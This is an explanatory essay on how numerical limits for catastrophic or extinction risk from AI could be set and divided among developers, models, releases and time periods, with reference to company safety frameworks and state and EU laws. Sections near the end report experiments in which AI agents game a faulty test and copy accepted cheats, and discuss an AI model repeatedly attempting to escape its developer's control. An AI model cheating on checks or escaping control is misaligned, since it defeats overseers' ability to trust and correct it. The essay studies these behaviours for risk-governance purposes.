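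An annual limit can still work for a one-off danger if even the worst year must meet it, with no averaging over safer years. A transition that takes less than a year may then carry a total extinction risk of at most one in 100 million, and one that takes five years may carry up to five times as much. If averaging were allowed, a developer could take a one-off risk of 1 in 5 million and still meet the limit over 20 years. Risks as large as those people currently discuss would need a far longer period. A one-off risk of 10%, for example, would have to be spread over about ten million years.

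### Russell's limit in the reference scenario

An annual limit must also specify who it applies to. The table shows the total risk that a limit of one in 100 million per year permits in the reference scenario, and how far Hubinger's 10% in ten years would exceed it.

| The limit applies to | Permitted each year | Permitted over 20 years | Expected deaths over 20 years | Excess of Hubinger's estimate |
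|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole industry | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 10 million | 1,600 | about 1 million times |
| each developer | 1 in 20 million | 1 in a million | 8,000 | about 210,000 times |
| each model | 1 in 5 million | 4 in a million | 32,000 | about 53,000 times |

The asteroid comparison supports the first row. The risk from asteroids is a single figure for the whole planet, so for AI to be no more dangerous than asteroids, the combined risk from all developers has to stay within the limit.

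The meltdown comparison seems to support the other rows, because regulators limit the risk of core damage for each reactor. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors had a one in ten million chance of a meltdown per year, a meltdown would happen somewhere about once every 23,000 years. Russell could instead have meant the chance of a meltdown anywhere in the world, which would support the first row. But each reactor would then need a limit of about 1 in 4.4 billion per year, far stricter than anything regulators require.

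Russell's Munich proposal suggests that a reactor corresponds to a model rather than a developer. Koch reports that Russell wants developers to prove, before they deploy a product, that the risk of losing control of it is below a fixed threshold. A regulator who checked each product against one in 100 million would permit a total of 1 in 5 million per year in the reference scenario, where 20 models are in service at any time. To keep the total at the level of the asteroid risk, each model's limit would have to be 1 in 2 billion per year. The stricter end of the range that Russell gave Whitworth, one in a billion, is twice this limit.

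Russell's claims about how far AI exceeds the limit are valid only for the first row. Estimates such as Hubinger's cover AI from every developer, so they must be compared with a limit on the whole industry. Judging one company against its own limit would first require an estimate of how much of the 10% that company is responsible for.

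## The units used in AI safety frameworks, laws and proposals

Russell's limit gives a probability and a period but doesn't specify whose AI it covers. Company safety frameworks, and the laws that refer to them, usually specify a model or a developer but no probability. A few researchers have proposed both a probability and a unit, though the unit is sometimes unclear.

### Society's tolerance or a developer's budget

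Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as "the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems". Taken literally, this is one total for all AI, whoever builds it. But they also compare the tolerance to a budget that developers may "spend" as they develop models. For example, a company that wanted to improve its models' coding might set aside more of its risk budget for cyberattacks. In their glossary, the tolerance belongs to "society or AI developers".

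One of their examples is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that "an LLM enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure". "An LLM" (large language model) could mean any such model in the world or one in particular. In the reference scenario, five developers have a total of 20 models in service at any time. If the limit covers all the models together, the chance of such damage is at most 10% per year. If the limit applies separately to each developer and the risks are independent, the chance could reach 41% per year. Under the same assumption, a limit for each model would allow 88%.

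Another example, described as fictional, suggests a limit per model. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, its developer must maintain a certain level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% per year. The test score describes a single model, so the 1% presumably does too. Twenty models at this limit would together have an 18% chance per year of causing at least one such loss.

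The ambiguity probably comes from the lack of a regulator that could set a limit for a whole society, since a company can only promise to limit its own risk. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, and ask companies to set their own only until that happens.

### Deployment windows

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for AI, adapted a method from British industry in which a company presents a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause serious harm. The developer would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe "during a deployment window" is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. The window is the length of time the AI operates in a particular setting, which depends on the developer's plans. Regulators would have to reassess the system before extending the window.

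The 0.1% covers the whole AI macrosystem, which is Clymer and colleagues' term for everything the developer wants to deploy, including for internal use. Running more copies of a model therefore does not increase the permitted risk. Their example of a macrosystem is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing how the company deploys the model. The developer first examines smaller parts of the macrosystem separately and then looks for dangers that arise when they interact.

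The length of the window matters more. The table assumes that each of the five developers in the reference scenario has one macrosystem that is always exactly at the limit, and that each developer gets a new 0.1% allowance whenever its window is renewed.

| Length of each window | Windows over 20 years | Total risk permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5 | 0.5% |
| 5 years | 20 | 2% |
| 1 year | 100 | 9.5% |
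| 3 months | 400 | 33% |
| 1 month | 1,200 | 70% |

Clymer and colleagues include catastrophes short of extinction, such as those that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes.

Their definition of causing a catastrophe creates another problem when there are several developers, because a macrosystem causes a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without it. Suppose terrorists build a weapon with one company's model but could have done so just as easily with a competitor's. The attack would still have been likely if either model alone had been unavailable, so neither company's AI counts as the cause, and the deaths don't count toward either company's limit.

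### Three components and a fixed number of steps

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the risk within a single AI system. They propose a program that monitors the system while it runs and intervenes when the estimated risk rises too high, for example by restricting its computing power. Datasets, hardware and models each have their own risk budget, and the three add up to the system's budget. Engineers divided Viking's allowance among the parts of the spacecraft in a similar way, but the AI system's budget is not part of a larger one. A second AI system would have three budgets of its own.

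The program aims to keep all three components within budget for the next T steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The simplest way to achieve this is to divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among the components and steps:

permitted failure probability per component per step = δ ÷ 3T

If δ is 1% and T is 100, each component may have a 1 in 30,000 chance of exceeding its budget at each step. A component can exceed its budget without harming anyone, so this is not the chance of a catastrophe.

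A step is one exchange between the system and its surroundings, so 100 steps might take a slow system a month and a fast one less than a second. The limit also does little to constrain the risk afterwards. Over 20 successive periods of 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of failure, the total chance could reach about 18%. Banerjee and Raju prove other results for systems that run indefinitely, but these require stronger assumptions, such as that interventions reliably bring excessive risk back down. The result for T steps also requires the program's probability estimates to be accurate to within a known error, which engineers could check for frequent failures but not for extinction.

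### One in 10,000 for each new GPT

In an online debate about pausing AI development, one participant proposed limiting the chance of extinction from each new model in OpenAI's GPT series to about 1 in 10,000, which they considered acceptable given the benefits of AI. They guessed that GPT-5 would carry about that much risk, and would have been content with releasing it and then pausing.

Another participant called this wild, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths per model. The first participant had suggested that AI could help with climate change and eventually nuclear war, but conceded that this might take a few more GPT models, each adding another 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. They thought AI progress would probably increase the risk from engineered pandemics before reducing it.

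It is also unclear what counts as a new GPT. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI lists six releases for which it had published safety findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. All six came between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If only whole-numbered generations count, none of the six counts towards the limit. If everything called GPT counts, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 do, and their combined permitted risk is 2 in 10,000. If every release counts, the combined permitted risk is 6 in 10,000.

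### What the companies promise

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define when severe risks "posed by a model or system" would be intolerable. They did not have to choose a probability, because they could base these thresholds on a model's abilities or safeguards instead of estimates of risk (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

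By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and none had stated a risk tolerance that combined the probability and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, and every company got less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance. The criteria come from a framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the assessment. The low scores therefore partly reflect how far companies are from the researchers' own proposal, although the finding that no company stated such a tolerance does not depend on the scoring.

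Some companies put numbers on the harm. Stelling and colleagues quoted OpenAI's definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but found it unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but set no tolerance for losing control of its AI. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. For misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, the company explicitly declined to set "risk acceptance criteria".

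Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. Earlier versions required safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", in the words of GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still states its standards in words rather than numbers. For instance, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

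The main unit in the new policy is the whole company on a particular date. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. On its website, Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) are that various risks are "low", "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

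Anthropic also rates individual models. In April, it judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It later gave Claude Opus 5 a "very low" rating for alignment risk, partly because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which had the same rating. Anthropic raised the rating to "low rather than very low" for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

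Ratings such as "very low" and "low" can be ranked but not added. If Fable 5 and Opus 5 each pose a very low risk, the two together might pose a very low risk or a low one. A rating's meaning also depends on whether it covers a month or a model's whole time in service.

OpenAI's promises apply to one model at a time. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose capabilities reach a level it calls High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the next level, Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach, but added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. According to the new document, the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk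 differently.

### What the laws count

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model, meaning one trained with a very large amount of computing power, and kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A hundred separate incidents with 40 deaths each would therefore all fall below the threshold. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law does not define this as a probability. A company could argue that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is not material, even though it means 8,000 expected deaths.

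The law attributes risk differently from Clymer and colleagues. Its test is whether a developer's activities would "materially contribute" to the harm. If terrorists used two companies' models to build one weapon, both companies could be responsible, even if either model alone would have been enough.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, resulting from a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. That version would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, again without giving a number for the risk. Before signing the act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

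The European Union's Code of Practice applies to each general-purpose AI model that poses what EU law calls systemic risk. Raman and colleagues quote its second draft, which asked companies to describe when they would stop developing such a model because they could not keep its risk "below an unacceptable level". The final version, from July 2025, also leaves companies to define acceptable risk and allows them to estimate risks in words instead of numbers.

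None of the three texts therefore sets a maximum probability. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three, so regulators are partly relying on companies to set limits that they have not set. California's penalties may discourage companies from setting a numerical limit. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be easier to show that a company had broken a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 than a promise to minimize it sufficiently.

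The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. Anthropic uses it for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses California's definition in separate documents. A "low" risk of harm on that global scale would be far more alarming than a "low" risk of an accident that injures 51 people, which could meet California's definition.

### What counts as one model?

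Developers usually train a large base model once, then adapt it into several products and keep updating them. The European Commission's guidance treats everything a company develops from one of these training runs as the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original computing power. California requires a new report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, so one model under the European guidance could count as several in California.

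The table applies the limit of 1 in 10,000 per model to the reference scenario under different ways of counting models. It assumes that each developer starts a new generation every two years, does one large training run a year and adapts each release into five specialized versions.

| What counts as one model | Number over 20 years | Total extinction risk permitted |
|---|---|---|
| a new generation | 50 | 0.5% |
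| a large training run | 100 | 1% |
| a release | 400 | 4% |
| a specialized version | 2,000 | 18% |
| a running copy | 40 million | practically 100% |

The lower rows probably overstate how much the actual risk would grow, because five versions of one base model are likely to share its flaws, so their risks are not independent. Anthropic expects to analyze similar models together, partly to avoid repeating itself, but must justify each grouping.

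The same model can also become more dangerous through better prompts, programs that let it carry out longer tasks, or access to other software. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their tests at fixed intervals, as well as whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a certain amount.

A limit per release misses models that a company uses only internally. In August 2026, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 would not have counted as a release, although Anthropic covered it in its August Risk Report. On November 30, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic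 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). During such a pause, no new risk would count towards a limit per release, however much the company used its latest models itself. The limit would also not cover training, although Campos and colleagues think a developer could lose control of a model at that stage.

### Choosing a favorable unit

With no numerical limit in force, developers have little reason to manipulate the unit yet. If a regulator introduced a limit, the easiest way to do so might be to shorten the period assessed. Suppose a developer's AI has a constant 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. That is ten times Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1%. Over a month, the chance is about 0.08%, below the threshold. The developer could pass twelve monthly assessments in a row without making the AI any safer.

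A developer could also choose when each assessment period ends. If it planned to give a model control of important systems in July, it could end one period in June and report a low risk for the first half of the year. The next assessment would have to include the change, but by then the developer might have customers who depended on the model.

A company could also split a large capability gain into ten small updates. If it compared each update only with the previous one, none might seem to need a new assessment. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to publish a new analysis when a public model is significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. Small improvements therefore add up until they trigger an analysis, though Anthropic decides what is significant. Its regular Risk Reports must also review decisions to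 start using certain internal models between reports, so the company cannot avoid scrutiny of those decisions just by timing them.

Reporting the risk for a tiny unit would be the most misleading option. In the reference scenario, a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction during its year in service has a risk of about 1 in 9 trillion per copy-hour. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds far more reassuring. Anyone who knows the number of copy-hours can convert the hourly figure back to the risk for the year, so a regulator could require developers to publish that number with every estimate.

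A regulator could prevent most of the other tricks by fixing the period and making a single assessment of everything a developer runs, including internal models. Clymer and colleagues' macrosystem already has that scope. But a company-wide total would not show which model posed most of the risk, so the regulator would still need an estimate for each model to decide which one to stop.

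## One global budget for AI or one for each developer

Even if a regulator fixed the period and assessed everything each company runs, it would still have to decide how to apply the limit across companies. In the reference scenario, five developers have 20 models in service at any time. The whole industry could share a limit of one in a million per year on the probability of extinction, or each developer or each model could receive the full amount.

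| Who gets one in a million per year | Limit for each developer | Limit for each model | Total permitted per year | Total permitted over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole industry, in equal shares | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 |
| each developer | 1 in a million | 1 in 4 million | 5 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| each model | 4 in a million | 1 in a million | 20 in a million | 1 in 2,500 |

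A regulator could also ignore the total and limit only marginal risk, the amount that each new model adds to a baseline. The total permitted then depends on the baseline and can be much higher than any figure in the table.

### The case for sharing

The main argument for a shared budget is that everyone bears the risk from all the developers, just as a neighbor of several reactors bears the risk from each. Anthropic accepts the premise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), writing that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

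No one can enforce a shared budget until it is divided among developers. Suppose the budget is 1 in a million, four developers each run a risk of 0.1 in a million, and a fifth runs 0.8 in a million. The total of 1.2 in a million is too high, but a shared budget alone doesn't determine which developer has to cut back. If each developer gets an equal share of 0.2 in a million, the fifth developer has to cut back.

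Once a regulator has divided the budget, each developer's share works much like a separate limit until the number of developers changes. If five more companies entered the industry, each share would fall from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 10 million.

### Unknown claimants and no enforcer

The existing developers would then have to halve their risk because somebody else started a company. They would have a strong reason to lobby against newcomers, and the budget could become a barrier to competition. A regulator could avoid this by holding back half the budget for future entrants, but it would have to guess how many will come. COSPAR's limits for Mars missions depended on a similar forecast, which turned out to be far too high.

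Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it even harder to predict how many people will need a share of the budget. Thousands of people may modify such a model without asking for a share. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), later modifications can also weaken a model's safety protections, so an assessment at release may understate the eventual risk. A regulator could count every foreseeable modification against the original developer's share in advance. That would keep the total risk within the budget if the forecast was right, but it might use up the developer's whole share.

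Rival states are the hardest case for a global budget. Suppose four developers each keep to a risk of 1 in 5 million per year, while a fifth, in a rival state beyond the regulator's reach, runs a risk of 1 in 1,000. The total is about 1,000 times the budget. A strict rule that nobody may operate once the budget is used up would close the four careful companies but reduce the total risk by less than 0.1%.

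No world regulator exists that could enforce a global total. If the United States, China and the European Union each gave its own developers a shared budget of one in a million, the permitted total would be three in a million. Anthropic suggests that third parties should judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers, and that countries should harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. It does not propose a numerical total.

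These problems would make a shared budget hard to run, but they do not make separate budgets safer. A government that controls only some developers can still choose a global total, estimate how much of it foreign developers will use, and limit its own developers to the rest. If the estimated risk from foreign developers alone exceeds the total, the government has to decide how much a small addition from its own developers matters.

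### Dividing by size, benefit or price

Equal shares are the simplest way to divide a budget, but they reward companies for splitting up. A developer that became two companies would receive two shares.

Dividing the budget in proportion to computing power removes that incentive, because a company that split in two would get the same total share. If one developer had half of the industry's computing power and another had 5%, their limits would be 1 in 2 million and 1 in 20 million per year. But a company could raise its limit by buying more chips. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but Koessler and colleagues consider it a very imperfect proxy for risk. A carefully monitored large model may be safer than a small one without safeguards, yet this rule would allow the large model more risk.

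Dividing the budget by expected benefit has a precedent in shipping. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators calculated aviation's benefit, measured by company revenue, for each death it risks, and applied that ratio to ships. For AI, revenue could be a poor measure of benefit. A company that sells entertainment might earn ten times as much as one that develops medicines, and so receive a share of the budget ten times as large. Fundamental scientific discoveries may bring their developer little revenue. If the regulator used forecasts of social benefit instead, every applicant would have a reason to exaggerate.

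With tradable permits, a regulator would fix the total risk and let developers buy and sell their shares. Suppose two developers each hold a permit for 0.2 in a million. If the first can halve its risk cheaply and the second can't, the first can sell the second a permit for 0.1 in a million. The total stays the same, and the industry spends less to meet it. Trading suits extinction risk better than local pollution in one respect. A factory that buys more pollution permits can leave its neighbors worse off, whereas everyone is equally exposed to the extinction risk from every developer.

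Such permits could be expensive. US agencies commonly value a life at $10 million, so the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction come to $80 billion. A share of 1 in 5 million per year would be worth $16 billion a year, before counting future generations.

Permits give developers a reason to underestimate their risk, because they can sell any allowance they appear not to need. If the first developer reported a risk of 0.02 in a million when the true figure was 0.2, it could sell permits for the remaining 0.18 in a million. The industry's true risk would then be as high as 1.18 in a million, though every company would appear to comply. Koessler and colleagues warn that any risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or have different assessors judge separate steps on the way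 to a disaster so that no single assessor controls the result.

Whatever the rule, the regulator would have to keep checking each model's risk. Banerjee and Raju argue that this risk changes with the data, the computing resources and the conditions of use.

### Failures with a common cause

The totals in the first table assume that the developers' risks can be added. If those risks shared a common cause, the total would be lower for the same risk per model, as it is for neighboring reactors.

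Most real cases would probably fall somewhere between independent failures and a single common cause. Suppose a fraction c of each model's risk p comes from a cause that affects all n models at once, and the rest is independent. For small risks, the total is approximately

p × [c + n(1 − c)]

| Share of each model's risk from the common cause | Total annual risk from 20 models at one in a million each |
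|---|---|
| none | 20 in a million |
| 50% | 10.5 in a million |
| 90% | 2.9 in a million |
| 99% | 1.2 in a million |
| all | 1 in a million |

Even when 90% of each model's risk comes from a common cause, separate budgets allow nearly three times the intended total. A regulator could justify ignoring the number of models only if almost all the risk were shared, and it would need good evidence of that.

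Insurers have studied how AI failures depend on one another because this dependence threatens their survival. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways AI losses can accumulate. Some losses come from a single point of failure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply about 80% of the market for the models that applications are built on, so a flaw at one of them could quickly spread to every application that uses its models. Other losses are correlated because separate systems have the same weakness or face the same outside shock, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) that works on nearly every model, or a court ruling that makes many companies liable at once. The remaining losses are systemic, arising from interactions among many AI agents, much as trading programs can set off a market crash by reacting to each other.

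If each model's own risk stays the same, correlation between models' failures lowers the overall probability of extinction, because one failure is already the worst possible outcome and further failures add nothing. Correlation is bad for an insurer, however, because thousands of claims may arrive together.

Systemic failures do not fit the formula, however. Assessing each model separately could miss dangers that arise only between models, as with the reactors at Fukushima. Neither a shared budget nor separate ones would then count those dangers. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full time.

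The large providers run more than one family of models, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and companies often fix new vulnerabilities quickly. These measures limit dependence, but they mainly keep services running. A backup from a competitor is little help if the first model has already done something irreversible.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested one kind of dependence directly. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 AI agents, counting an agent again in each round it played, and Vaid registered the design of each experiment before running it. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that any correct solution would fail. They were instructed not to write code just to pass that test and were allowed to report the problem instead.

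When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat often failed to stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

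Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Honest agents that posted warnings kept the share at 12%. No agent cheated on a second problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

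Copying between agents differs from a common cause that leaves each model's own risk unchanged. Suppose four agents each have a 7% chance of cheating. If they are independent, the chance that at least one cheats is 25%, and the expected number of cheaters is 0.28. If each of the others has a 94% chance of copying an agent that cheats, the chance of at least one cheater is still 25%, but the expected number rises to about one. Copying would make no difference to the risk of a disaster that a single agent could cause. But if a disaster required many agents to cooperate, tests of agents working alone could greatly understate the danger.

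The experiments are weaker evidence about dependence between developers. The first 14 used a single OpenAI model, and five of the six frontier models in the study came from OpenAI. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. That suggests models from different companies may not fail together, but Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cheating on a coding test is also very different from causing extinction. The results count against assuming that AI failures are independent, but they don't provide a value for c in the formula.

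### After a failed attempt

Clymer and colleagues argue that the formula for independent exposures can also mislead because developers react to failed attempts. Suppose an AI model repeatedly tries to escape its developer's control, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the formula gives a 63% chance of escape. But if the developer notices one in ten failed attempts and shuts the model down the first time it notices one, the chance falls to about 1%, because most of the 1,000 attempts never happen.

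The reduction requires the attempts to happen one after another. If 1,000 copies all tried at the same moment, the developer could not learn from the first failure in time. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 63% if the attempts were independent, or 0.1% if shared conditions made them all succeed or fail together.

A response at one company may not protect the others either. A failed escape might reveal a flaw that every developer's models share, but the company involved has reasons to keep quiet. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will ever voluntarily disclose near misses that could hurt their reputation, and think governments will have to require some disclosure. A shared budget could make the problem worse, since a developer that reported a near miss might lose part of its share. A regulator could reduce the incentive to stay silent by imposing a larger cut on developers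 that hide near misses.

AI systems may learn from failures too. In Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. If each failure makes the next attempt more likely or more skillful, the formula's result is too low rather than too high.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Limiting marginal risk seems to avoid the problem of dividing a budget, because each developer answers only for the risk it adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this approach where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, since a company should not have to account for every cyberattack in the world. They also want the increase in risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

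Measuring marginal risk is less useful when AI creates the danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of AI have no baseline without AI. The marginal risk of extinction from loss of control, compared with a world without AI, is the total risk. It looks smaller only if the baseline includes other AI systems.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a baseline such as the technology of 2023 with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Under the second baseline, total risk can rise unnoticed, as Ziosi and colleagues also warn.

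The reference scenario shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the first model is allowed a risk of one in a million during its year in service, and each later model is allowed one in a million more than the riskiest model before it. The 400th model is then allowed a risk of 1 in 2,500. If the risks are independent, the total allowed for all 400 models is nearly 8%. If the baseline were fixed at the level of risk before AI, every model would have to stay within one in a million, and the total would be 1 in 2,500.

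A relative limit would grow even faster. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and specifically object to comparing each open-weight release with the previous one. If a developer made every model 10% riskier than its last and released four a year, the risk per model would double in less than two years and rise about 2,000-fold in 20 years.

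It is also unclear whether the baseline should include what competitors are expected to do. Koessler and colleagues warn that if it does, each company may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

A comment on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives an example with three developers in which the total risk is 89.28% and the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points. The figures fit a case in which each developer independently has an 80% chance of building a dangerous AI, with a 90% chance of disaster if any of them does. Each developer could correctly claim to add only 2.88 points to the risk from the other two. Those three additions total 8.64 points, which leaves about 81 points for which no developer takes responsibility.

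This gap almost disappears when the risks are small and independent. If each developer's risk is one in a million, the third developer adds almost exactly that much to the total. Marginal accounting therefore fails most badly when the total is already high, or when several companies could each cause the same disaster.

It is still reasonable to consider how much risk a model adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers the added risk minimal if an open model merely copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. Banning such a model would burden its users and protect hardly anyone. But the framework cautions that a comparison at release does not determine how much harm will follow. For example, DeepSeek-R1's better reasoning could make misuse more practical if people can bypass its safeguards.

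### When a competitor is less careful

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred in them, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker security for a model that is not much more capable than publicly available models that have weaker security.

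When Williams and colleagues reviewed it, Meta's policy reserved its highest risk rating for a model without which a given disaster would not occur. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet that criterion, because the attack could happen without it. Clymer and colleagues' definition of causing a catastrophe has the same gap.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably tell when lowering their safeguards would leave the total risk unchanged. A company would have to know its competitor's abilities and safeguards, although it often struggles to assess its own. For deliberate misuse, the total risk would stay the same only if criminals also knew about the riskier model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. The argument for lowering safeguards is weaker still for loss of control, the case closest to extinction. If one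 risky model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second could double the probability of an escape, and several escaped models might make each other more dangerous. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The current policy, in force since July 2026, instead separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could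 become less safe.

The policy attaches conditions to this reasoning. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even when its own contribution to them is limited.

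GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises that a company would break, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, in effect argues that the change is smaller than it looks, because earlier versions already warned that the company might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

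Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models, if necessary, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until it matches their safety. Neither promise applies when a close competitor is careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then.

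Neither promise applies when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are, which it expects to happen often. If all five developers in the reference scenario adopted the same policy and were equally careful, but could not prove it to each other, none would be bound to wait. An outside auditor that all five trusted could change that without a global budget, by giving each company the evidence its promise depends on.
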